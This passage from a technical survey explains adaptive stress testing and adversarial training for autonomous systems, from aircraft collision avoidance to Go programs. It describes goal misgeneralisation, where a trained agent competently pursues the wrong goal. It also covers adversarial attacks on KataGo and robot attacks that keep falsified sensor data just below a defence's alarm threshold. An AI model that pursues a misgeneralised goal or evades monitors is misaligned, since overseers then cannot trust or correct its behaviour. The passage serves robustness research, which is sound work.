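*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues state the problem as

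$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{\text{end}}}\ \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{\text{end}}\in E$$

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the state of the simulation, and E is the set of failure states. The product is the likelihood of the sequence of disturbances. The goal of the search is to find the most likely sequence that ends in a failure.

The adversary is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. At every step before the end, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood, so less likely disturbances earn less. If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus R. If the run ends safely, it loses d points, where d measures how far the run was from failing. The distance term lets the program learn from near misses before it has found any failure.

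The bonus has to be large enough for a failure to score higher than a near miss. In the drone example, four pushes of 2 m score −8 plus the bonus. Four pushes of 1 m lose only 2 points for likelihood but leave the drone 4 m from the edge, for a total of −6. The failure therefore scores higher only if the bonus is above 2. Once the program has found a failure, it looks for a more likely path to failure, since a more severe crash adds nothing to the score.

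Lee and colleagues also had to test software whose inner state they couldn't read, so they controlled the simulator's random numbers. A *seed* is a number that determines a random-number generator's output, so the same sequence of seeds always replays the same run. The adversary chooses one seed per step, without access to the software's inner state.

It searches the possible sequences with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method also used in game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a seed, and each node is the sequence of seeds that leads to it. At a node, the program selects the seed with the highest value of

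$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Q is the average reward that followed this seed in earlier runs, N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of times the program has tried this seed there. The square root favours seeds the program has rarely tried, and the constant c controls how strongly. Since there are far too many seeds to try them all, the program adds new ones slowly. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits. When a run leaves the tree, the program completes it with random seeds, and it records the best run so far.

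### Aircraft on a collision course

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. The pilots always obeyed instructions, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

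The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison, the researchers gave tree search and random sampling the same computing time on a laptop. Random sampling found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters at any time limit they tried.

The 18% and 25% are not accident rates, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered the aircraft towards each other. Many of the failures needed several unlucky events at once, such as a sharp turn and a steep descent during the pilot's delay. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the researchers couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

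The most useful result for designers came from the encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages, and the system told them all to keep the same climb rate as they closed in on each other. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other failures were harder to fix, because earlier alerts would protect against some sudden manoeuvres but would also give pilots more unnecessary warnings.

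Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. They ran two simulators from the same seeds and rewarded the adversary for making one system fail while the other kept the aircraft apart. They kept the ten highest-reward runs from each of 2,700 starting positions, or 27,000 in all. Near collisions occurred in 28 runs from 10 starting positions when the target was ACAS X, and in 39 runs from 22 starting positions when it was TCAS. This agrees with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. The same comparison could help engineers check whether a software update has introduced new faults.

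### A car at a pedestrian crossing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' movements and the car's sensor errors. The researchers compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose in each state.

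They measured computation in simulator steps. For tree search, they multiplied the average number of steps needed to find a collision in one run by 100, to allow for the repeated runs a tester would want. The table also shows the single-run figure.

| Pedestrians' starting positions | Tree search, as published | Tree search, one run | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million |
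| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million |

Koren and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search, but their figures show this in only two of the three scenarios. In the other, where a pedestrian started 4 m away, it needed 43% as many, and a single tree search found a collision in far fewer steps than the neural network. The two counts also measure different things, since the neural network's count runs until it settles on a solution. The evidence suggests that learning scales better to harder problems, though it comes from only three small scenarios.

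The neural network found more likely collisions in all three scenarios. Part of its lead came from tree search adding small sensor errors that did not help cause the crash but lowered its likelihood. In the scenario with one pedestrian 2 m away, tree search scored −131 and the neural network −62. Without those errors, tree search would have scored −71.

In two scenarios the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. This is a problem with the test because such crashes, as Koren and colleagues concede, don't show a designer how to improve the car. Only the scenario in which the pedestrian started 4 m away exposed a fault in the car, which ignored people until they had stepped into the road. The researchers already knew about this fault, because they had chosen an unsafe driving program to see whether the search could exploit it.

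### Unavoidable crashes and repeated ones

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) identifies two faults in adaptive stress testing. The method finds crashes that no driver could have avoided, such as a pedestrian running into a stopped car, and it keeps finding the same kind of crash. The paper addresses both faults by changing the adversary's reward.

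To deal with unavoidable crashes, they use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that define a safe distance and the correct response when a car gets closer than that. With their experiment's settings, a car travelling at 11.1 m/s needs about 9 m to stop for a stationary obstacle, so it must start braking at least that far away. The adversary earns full reward only if the car breaks the rules for more than a set fraction of the run before the crash.

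The researchers trained an adversary with each reward and sampled 1,000 sequences of disturbances from it. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. Under the new one, the car broke the rules at some point before every crash, and in most cases it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors made it drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping.

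The result depends on how the rules assign blame. If the designers assumed braking at 0.5 g instead of 0.7 g, the safe distance would grow from 9 m to about 12.6 m. A car that began to brake 11 m away would then be at fault, though not under the original settings. Corso and colleagues advise industrial users to choose these settings carefully. *Minimax regret*, which compares a policy with the best one for the same conditions, is another way to discount tests that no policy could pass.

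A search tends to repeat itself when one kind of crash earns the highest reward. Corso and colleagues added a bonus for crashes whose paths differ from those already found. To measure the difference, they divided each path into the same number of segments, found the centre of each segment, and averaged the distances between matching centres. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, counting any approach within half a metre as a failure.

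| Type of failure | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two faults in the cars that the original search had missed. The pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, since this experiment didn't include the rules about blame. The researchers left combining the two rewards for later work.

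Distance between paths is also an imperfect measure of variety, because one software error can cause crashes in many places and different errors can produce almost the same path. An engineer still has to inspect the failures and group them by cause.

### Tests that don't depend on the controller

Akella and colleagues, whose timed specifications appeared in the previous section, avoid searching for the weaknesses of one particular controller. They ask instead how much room a test leaves for *any* controller to succeed. For this they use *barrier functions*, which work like the margin g but also limit how fast the margin may shrink:

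$$\frac{dg}{dt}\ \geq\ -\alpha g$$

The constant α (alpha) sets how quickly the agent may approach the edge. The closer it gets, the more slowly it must move. If the agent always satisfies this condition, it never crosses the edge.

In a simplified example, a drone can fly back towards the centre of its corridor at up to 4 m/s, and α is 1 per second. When its margin is 3 m, it can satisfy the condition against an outward wind of up to 7 m/s, because 4 − 7 = −3. At a margin of 1 m, the limit is 5 m/s. A tester can therefore apply the strongest wind that leaves a safe response, weakening it as the drone nears the edge. Under this wind, a drone that starts with a 3 m margin never leaves the corridor if its controller always uses the full 4 m/s, but leaves after about 0.9 seconds if the controller uses only 2 m/s.

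To calculate these winds, the tester needs to know how the drone moves and how much force it can exert, but not how its controller works. Akella and colleagues extend the idea to tasks in which a robot must also reach a goal by a deadline. They construct a measure of difficulty for each state and prove that their procedure finds the hardest available test by that measure. They demonstrate the procedure in simulation and on real robots.

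Such tests make good benchmarks because the same method can challenge every controller for a given machine. They have two drawbacks compared with a search aimed at one controller. First, a test that always applies the hardest conditions could miss a bug that appears only under mild ones. Second, choosing the hardest conditions at each moment may not produce the hardest test overall. An adversary that planned ahead might leave a path open at first to trap the robot later.

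### Ships with an adversary that learns

Recent work has applied adaptive stress testing to larger simulations. Sitorus and colleagues tested a ship's collision-avoidance system in a *co-simulation*, which connects separate models of parts such as the engine, rudder and autopilot. Companies can keep their designs secret by supplying these models as compiled programs, so the adversary has access to only part of the simulation's state.

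The adversary controlled two other ships. An earlier version of the method controlled only one and found near collisions but no actual ones. Other researchers had let the adversary steer continuously, which could produce jerky, unrealistic courses. In this study, the adversary chose up to five waypoints for each ship, within a maximum angle of 30°. The reward favoured smooth courses and guided the ships towards an interception.

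The researchers trained the adversary on 100 traffic situations with each of three learning algorithms, repeating the training five times for each. The table shows how many of the 100 situations ended in a collision with the ship under test.

| Learning algorithm | Mean | Range over five runs | Mean training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO, which remembers earlier observations | 66.8% | 64–69% | 5.4 days |
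| PPO, the same method without memory | 65.2% | 58–71% | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 51.8% | 43–57% | 7.1 days |

Sitorus and colleagues attribute the top score partly to memory, which should help when the adversary can't see everything. The evidence for this is weak, because the two versions of PPO differ by only 1.6 percentage points and the version without memory produced the best single run. Memory may have made the results more consistent, but five runs are too few to be sure.

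The collision rates also don't show how the adversaries would do in new traffic, because the researchers scored each one on the same 100 situations it had trained on. They compared the three algorithms with each other but not with randomly chosen waypoints. The avoidance system was a simple demonstration model that could respond to only one ship at a time, a weakness its designers already knew about. The other ships had no avoidance systems, and the study doesn't separate avoidable collisions from those that no system could have prevented. Corso and colleagues had tried to correct the same fault in 2019.

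In the most revealing experiment, the researchers replaced the original system, which always turned to starboard (right) to avoid a collision, with a version that turned to port (left). The trained adversary's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. They then trained the adversary for another 10 million steps, alternating at random between the two versions, and it caused collisions in 55% of situations.

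The adversary had learned to exploit a turn to starboard and was poor at exploiting a turn to port, so the fall to 19% is not good evidence that the new version was much safer. A team that reuses an old adversary after a software update can't tell whether a better result reflects an improvement or an outdated test. Retraining the adversary can reduce this problem, but each run takes several days, which makes updates considerably slower.

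### Generating a worst-case distribution

The searches described so far return individual scenarios. In the distributionally robust problem, the adversary chooses a probability distribution, and an engineer may want to draw thousands of scenarios from it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues train a neural network to generate such scenarios in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025). Xie also co-wrote *Assured Autonomy*, whose stress tests need generators of this general kind.

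The method uses a *transport map* T, a rule that moves each ordinary scenario x to a more harmful one, T(x). For a fixed policy θ, the adversary solves

$$\max_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_0}\left[C(\theta, T(x)) - \frac{\|x - T(x)\|^2}{2\gamma}\right]$$

As before, P₀ is the nominal distribution and C is the loss. The second term is the distance penalty from the previous section, written for each scenario separately. A larger γ (gamma) weakens this penalty and lets the adversary move scenarios further.

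The program begins with a copy of every recorded scenario. At each step, it moves each copy in the direction that increases the loss fastest, while the penalty pulls the copy back towards its starting point. It also adjusts the policy to reduce the loss on the moved copies, although an engineer testing a fixed policy could leave this out. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict where each copy goes. After training, the network can move a new scenario in one calculation, whereas earlier methods had to repeat the search each time.

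Because the program follows the local slope of the loss, it can miss the worst case. Consider a shop that loses 4 for every missing unit of stock and 1 for every unsold unit, with γ set to 5. On one recorded day, demand was 5 units below the stock. A small fall in demand increases the loss, so the program lowers demand by another 5 units, beyond which the penalty would grow faster than the loss. The loss is then 10 and the penalty 2.5, leaving the adversary with 7.5. If the program had raised demand by 20 units instead, the loss would have been 60 and the penalty 40, leaving 20. But it would first have had to pass through demand levels with a lower loss. Cheng and colleagues prove that their method converges, but when γ is large the proof guarantees only that it reaches a point where small changes bring no further gain.

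Their experiments are small. The first was a regression problem on 200 artificial points in two dimensions. With γ at 0.5, their method reached the same solution as an older method that solved the adversary's problem afresh at each step, but it needed 751 evaluations of the adversary's slope instead of 1,078.

They then used 1,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 2,000 from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures of objects. The adversary changed a compressed description of each image rather than its pixels, so that small moves would produce recognisable images. The description had 32 numbers for a digit and 256 for a colour picture. The trained network also changed images it had not seen before in ways that looked meaningful, and the original classifier often assigned the changed images to another class.

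These results support the claim that the map works on new data, but they also raise the problem of impossible tests again. If the adversary turns a 4 into something people would read as a 9, the test counts the correct answer "9" as an error. Limiting the distance reduces this risk only if the distance reflects what people see.

Cheng and colleagues cite autonomous vehicles, power systems and healthcare as motivation, but they tested no deployed agent and no simulator of one. Applying the method to an agent would raise another difficulty, because the adversary's search depends on how the loss changes when a scenario moves slightly. Engineers can compute this directly for a neural classifier, but for a compiled program such as the ACAS X prototype they would have to estimate it from many extra runs or return to a black-box search.

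## Training policies against an adversary

After a search finds failures, engineers have to change the policy so that the worst conditions the search can find do as little damage as possible. The simplest approach is to add each failure to the training data and retrain the policy. The new policy usually has a different worst case, so engineers then have to repeat the search.

### Taking turns

Most training methods therefore alternate between the two players:

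1. Hold the policy fixed and improve the adversary until it finds conditions that cause a large loss.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and improve the policy under those conditions.
3. Repeat until neither player gains much from another round.

Engineers use the same loop to train safety filters and agents that run on language models, which later sections cover.

The loop may never settle. In the first section's ridge-and-valley example, the ridge route does badly in a west wind and the valley route in an east wind. If the policy starts with the ridge, the adversary chooses a west wind. The policy switches to the valley, the adversary switches to an east wind, and the policy returns to the ridge. Each new route looks good only until the adversary responds, and then the policy loses 100 again.

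Smaller steps don't solve the problem. Let p be the probability that the drone takes the ridge and q the probability of a west wind. The expected loss is

$$55 + 180\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

When both probabilities are one half, neither player can gain by changing. If p is slightly higher, the adversary gains by raising q, and once q is above one half, the designer gains by lowering p. Suppose that at each step both players simultaneously shift their own probability by a tenth of the other's distance from one half. Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the probabilities circle the point where both are one half about once every 63 steps, and their distance from it grows from 0.10 to about 0.16 after 100 steps. If the players move in turn, the probabilities keep circling but don't drift outwards.

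Cheng and colleagues, whose generator of worst-case distributions appeared in the previous section, note that updates like these can oscillate even in games this simple. Shrinking the steps over time steadies the updates but slows training. Another option is to solve the adversary's problem fully before each small change to the policy, which takes more computation per change. A strong enough penalty on the adversary's moves also helps, because the adversary then has a single best reply that changes gradually with the policy.

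An older remedy is *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach the minimax strategies in any two-player game with finitely many options and directly opposed interests. In the wind example, they approach the coin toss, with its expected loss of 55. Engineers can't usefully average the parameters of several neural networks, so they often keep copies of old adversaries and train the policy against a mixture.

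### Robust Markov decision processes

When an agent has a manageable number of states and actions, designers can avoid the loop and calculate a robust policy directly. They use a *robust Markov decision process*, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the probabilities of moving between states are known only to lie in a set. Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the standard treatments in 2005. The value of a state s satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

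$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here a is the agent's action, s′ is the next state, and r is the immediate reward. 𝒫(s,a) contains the transition probabilities the adversary may choose after that action. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Because r is a reward, the designer takes the maximum and the adversary takes the minimum.

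For a short mission, the designer can set γ to 1 and work backwards from the end. Suppose a drone is halfway to its destination with a low battery. If it flies on, it has an 80% to 95% chance of arriving, for a reward of 100, and otherwise crashes, for a reward of −400. Landing early earns 20. At a nominal arrival probability of 90%, flying on is worth 50 and is the better choice. The adversary sets the probability to 80%, which makes flying on worth 0, so the robust policy lands and the state has a value of 20.

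The designer then works back to the decision at the depot. The drone reaches the halfway point with a full battery at least 70% of the time, and from there it always completes the trip and earns 100. Launching is therefore worth at least 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. If sending a van earns 70, the robust policy launches the drone and lands it halfway if the battery is low.

If an agent's task has no fixed end, a computer starts with a guess at every value and applies the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 50 passes remove more than 99% of it.

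This calculation depends on *rectangularity*, the assumption that the adversary can choose separately at each state and action. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind, taking 10 minutes against the wind and 6 minutes with it. The round trip takes 16 minutes whether the wind comes from the east or the west. A rectangular adversary can impose a headwind in both directions, so the trip takes 20 minutes. With an 18-minute battery, the robust policy would refuse the flight, although the battery would last in either steady wind.

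Dropping rectangularity would remove this excess caution, but the designer could no longer work out each state's worst case separately, and the computation is much harder in general. Adding information to the state sometimes avoids this trade-off. For example, the delivery robot's budget of three delays links all ten legs of its route. If the state includes the number of delays so far, the adversary can choose at each leg without exceeding the budget.

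The sets also need sensible limits. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an early method that planned for the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, and which did more harm than good in later experiments. They also object that robust Markov decision processes require approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities everywhere. To learn the probabilities around a crash from experience, the agent would have to visit the states it should avoid.

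### Adversaries that push robots

A walking robot has too many possible states to list a value for each in a table. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) instead trained two neural networks in alternation. One controlled a simulated robot, and the other pushed the robot's body or feet and earned reward whenever the first lost reward.

The researchers chose forces because many modelling errors have the same effect as a push. Extra friction, for example, acts like a force opposing the foot's motion. A robot that learns to withstand well-aimed pushes might therefore cope with floors and loads its designers never simulated.

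They trained 50 policies for each task, starting from different random settings, and compared them with policies trained without an adversary. Even with no pushes during the test, the adversarially trained policies had higher average scores on all four of the harder tasks. The best policies from each method had closer scores. The best adversarially trained policy scored higher for a running robot (5,444 against 5,093) and a two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower for a swimmer and a one-legged hopper.

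The new policies also did better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction, which is the more useful result because neither change was part of the training. Their advantage against a newly trained adversary is less surprising, since they had practised against similar ones.

Pinto and colleagues capped the force the adversary could apply and warned that very large forces make learning unstable. If every push knocks the robot over, it never learns to walk. Later researchers have spent much of their effort on this problem.

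- *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combined a version of fictitious play for neural networks with rewards that were not exact opposites. When the researchers trained a new adversary against the finished driving policy, its failure rate stayed at zero, while the baseline's performance fell rapidly.
- *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) used a group of adversaries and updated only the most damaging ones. Policies trained against one adversary coped fairly well with random noise, but policies trained against the group did better against a newly trained attacker. Updating the whole group gave poor results, even against the group's own worst member.
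- *LiRA* (2024) adjusted the adversary's strength automatically while a real robot learned for about 80 minutes. The disturbances stayed weak in the first half, while the robot learned the basics, and later grew. The robot learned to reduce its stiffness and step in the direction of a push.

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) attributes the instability partly to the adversary, which can learn faster than the policy and become too aggressive. Earlier work by the same researchers subtracted a penalty for large disturbances from the adversary's reward. The new method instead limits disturbances by building the ratio of cost to disturbance into the adversary's objective. A push of 10 newtons that causes a cost of 50 (5 per newton) scores higher than a push of 20 newtons that causes a cost of 80 (4 per newton), so pushing harder does not by itself raise the adversary's score.

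### Regret instead of loss

Even an adversary of reasonable strength can select conditions that no policy could handle. Suppose the drone from the first section may also meet a storm that causes a loss of 1,000 on either route. Both routes now have a worst-case loss of 1,000, so minimax ranks them equally, although the long route is still much better in gusts.

*Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, replaces the loss with the amount the designer could have saved by knowing the conditions in advance:

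$$\min_{\theta}\max_{x}\left[C(\theta,x)-\min_{\theta'}C(\theta',x)\right]$$

As before, θ is the policy, x is the set of circumstances, and C is the loss. The subtracted term is the lowest loss any policy θ′ could achieve in the same circumstances.

| Route | Regret in calm | Regret in gusts | Regret in a storm | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 70 | 0 | 1,000 | 70 |
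| Long | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 15 |

The storm causes no regret because neither route would have avoided the loss. The worst regret is 70 for the short route and 15 for the long one, so the designer chooses the long route.

However, a disaster produces no regret only if every policy on the designer's list would have suffered it. Suppose the drone can also stay on the ground, with a loss of 60 in any weather. Each route now has a regret of 940 in the storm, while staying on the ground has a regret of at most 50, so the drone should stay on the ground. If the designer had left that option off the list, each route would have had zero regret in the storm despite a loss of 1,000.

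### Generating training environments

Regret is especially useful when the adversary builds the whole training environment. An adversary that minimises a robot's score in a maze can wall off the goal, which teaches the robot nothing. An adversary that maximises regret has no reason to do this, because no other policy could reach the goal either. It has to build mazes that the robot fails but another policy could solve.

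Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 with an algorithm called PAIRED. Since nobody knows the best possible score in a new maze, PAIRED trains a second robot and estimates regret as the difference between the two robots' scores. The adversary's reward is that difference, so it learns to find mazes the second robot can solve and the first cannot. As the first robot improves, the adversary has to find harder mazes, which produces a curriculum.

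*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) covers two related methods for settings with other players. MAESTRO chooses the environment and the opponent together, because a racetrack that is easy against one rival may be hard against another. MADRID searches for situations in which an already trained agent plays badly, without training a new adversary.

### When the agent learns the wrong goal

A policy can fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to run to that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

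Training on average performance barely discourages this. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes and the maximum reward is 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal when such mazes are no more common than the training error the designer tolerates. A regret-maximising adversary would concentrate training on the mazes where the mouse misses the cheese, until running to the corner no longer earned a high average reward.

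Their second theorem concerns policies whose worst expected regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. Such a policy scores within ε of the best possible under any distribution of the mazes the adversary could have chosen. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy does perfectly in all of them, and the lowest achievable worst regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore at most ε on average over any distribution of them. The theorem assumes that training has already found such a policy, which is the difficult part.

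The researchers tested this in three maze environments, varying the share of revealing mazes, in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes needed about 10% revealing mazes to learn the right goal in two of the environments, and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The most flexible of these methods, ACCEL, keeps the mazes with the highest regret and makes small random changes to them. When it had the exact best possible score for each maze, it resisted the wrong goal in all three environments at every non-zero share.

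Designers rarely have those exact scores. A more practical version of ACCEL estimated the best possible score from the highest score the agent had achieved so far. In the hardest environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. The agent was unlikely to score highly by chance in the revealing mazes, so the estimated regret there was low even though the true regret was high, and the adversary concentrated on the wrong mazes.

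The approach also needs an adversary that can produce revealing mazes and a reward that remains correct in them. Designers often write a reward with ordinary cases in mind, so it may be wrong in the rare cases that matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that training on the plain worst-case score can produce the wrong goal if some mazes offer little reward to any policy. Such mazes draw the adversary away from the revealing ones, as the storm did in the drone example.

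### The Go programs

The most demanding tests of adversarial training come from the board game Go, in which players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. Go should favour the defender because its rules are fixed and it can be simulated perfectly, so designers don't have to guess at an uncertainty set. The best programs are also far stronger than any human player and train by playing against themselves, so they already face an opponent that tries to win.

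In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues reported a serious weakness in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. It played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. Human experts could copy this *cyclic attack*.

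Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 began a small share of the program's training games with positions typical of the cyclic attack. This cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%. With further training, which used 8% as much computing power as the defence, the adversary found a variant of the attack that won 92% of games.

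For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran the alternating loop for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

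The table shows how often new adversaries won. KataGo examines possible continuations before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, first defence | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program | Same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
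| Same program | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, first defence extended | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the loop | Final adversary of the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from the research team's own summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024). The new "gift" attack led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and of the latest cyclic attack to the training data in February 2024, but the May 2024 version still lost 56% of its games to another cyclic adversary.

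Each version of KataGo could usually beat all earlier adversaries, because its training data still included games against them, and each adversary could beat all earlier versions of KataGo. The loop therefore did not go in circles as the wind game did, but the defences didn't generalise. The later attacks were mostly small variations on the ring, which people found no harder to answer than the original but which were new problems for KataGo. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, agreed that the separately trained adversary's attack and the attacks on the transformer were still cyclic.

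The transformer also lost, so the convolutional network cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself gets little incentive to explore positions that the copies also misjudge.

The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, despite using 1,401 days of graphics-processor time. However, a low win rate can also reflect a weak attacker. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures a program's *exploitability* by the win rate of the best opponent trained against it, and notes that the result is limited by the algorithm used to train that opponent. During the loop, three versions of KataGo seemed unusually robust, but the final adversary beat them too. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

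These results are a poor guide to how a drone will cope with weather, which doesn't adapt to the drone's policy. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any *fixed* attack. The warning applies mainly to agents with human opponents who can practise against them. The attackers in these experiments had generous access, since they could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, though they couldn't see its internal parameters. Tseng and colleagues propose training on a much larger variety of attacks or updating the program while attackers are still probing it.

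### Attack and defence on a humanoid robot

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports a similar contest for a simulated humanoid robot that has to reach a goal. Some software agents revised attack programs, which falsified sensor readings or injected motor commands, while others revised the defence.

The robot reached the goal in all 16 runs without an attack, half of which had the defence switched on. Without the defence, 30 of 40 attacks disrupted the mission. With both an attack and the defence, the robot reached the goal in 25 of 120 episodes. Ninety of these episodes used attacks that had succeeded against the undefended robot, and the defence saved the mission in only 11 of them.

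In the other 30 episodes, the attacks had failed against the undefended robot, yet the defended robot reached the goal in only 14. The defence may have reacted badly to false data, or the same attack may have different effects from run to run.

The attackers adapted much as they had in Go. Once the defence could reject sudden false readings from the motion sensor, another attack kept its errors just below the alarm threshold. A different attack falsified the robot's reported progress towards the goal, raising it slowly enough to stay within the defence's speed limit. The defenders fixed particular failures, but some classes of attack still worked.

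### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that doesn't need anyone to find the dangerous conditions in advance. It keeps a collection of *world models*, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions, and updates their probabilities as it observes more. At each step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest.

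Suppose a drone's three most likely models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 8%. An untried shortcut is worth 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third, which includes a power line. The usual route is worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With β at 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the shortcut, which is worth at least 0.8 under both. With β at 0.95, it also considers the third and takes the usual route.

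Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

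Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove a safety result for any event E that has never happened, such as a collision with a power line. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the probability the agent initially gave the true world model. The constant c_E compares this with the initial probability of a "doom" model, which matches the true model until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the doom model's probability never falls relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the doom model and gives any action that would cause E a worst-case value of zero. It then picks another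 action or asks the mentor.

The designers don't have to describe E or even know that it is dangerous. But the agent also avoids harmless new events, because it has a doom model for those too. The mentor can still cause E, and the result doesn't cover an event that has already happened.

The guarantee rests on several strong assumptions. The true world must be among the agent's models, and the mentor's behaviour must be among its models of the mentor. A computer must be able to recognise E within limits on time and memory that the designers set. The true rewards must always exceed some small positive number. The required pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, limiting the risk to 1% requires β to be 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent assigns the truth a higher probability when it starts acting.

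The performance results apply only in the long run and do not establish when the agent will match its mentor. No one can build the agent in its general form, because calculating over all its world models is intractable. Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal that practical methods might approximate, but leave open how much of the guarantee an approximation would keep.

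## Keeping the agent inside the envelope at run time

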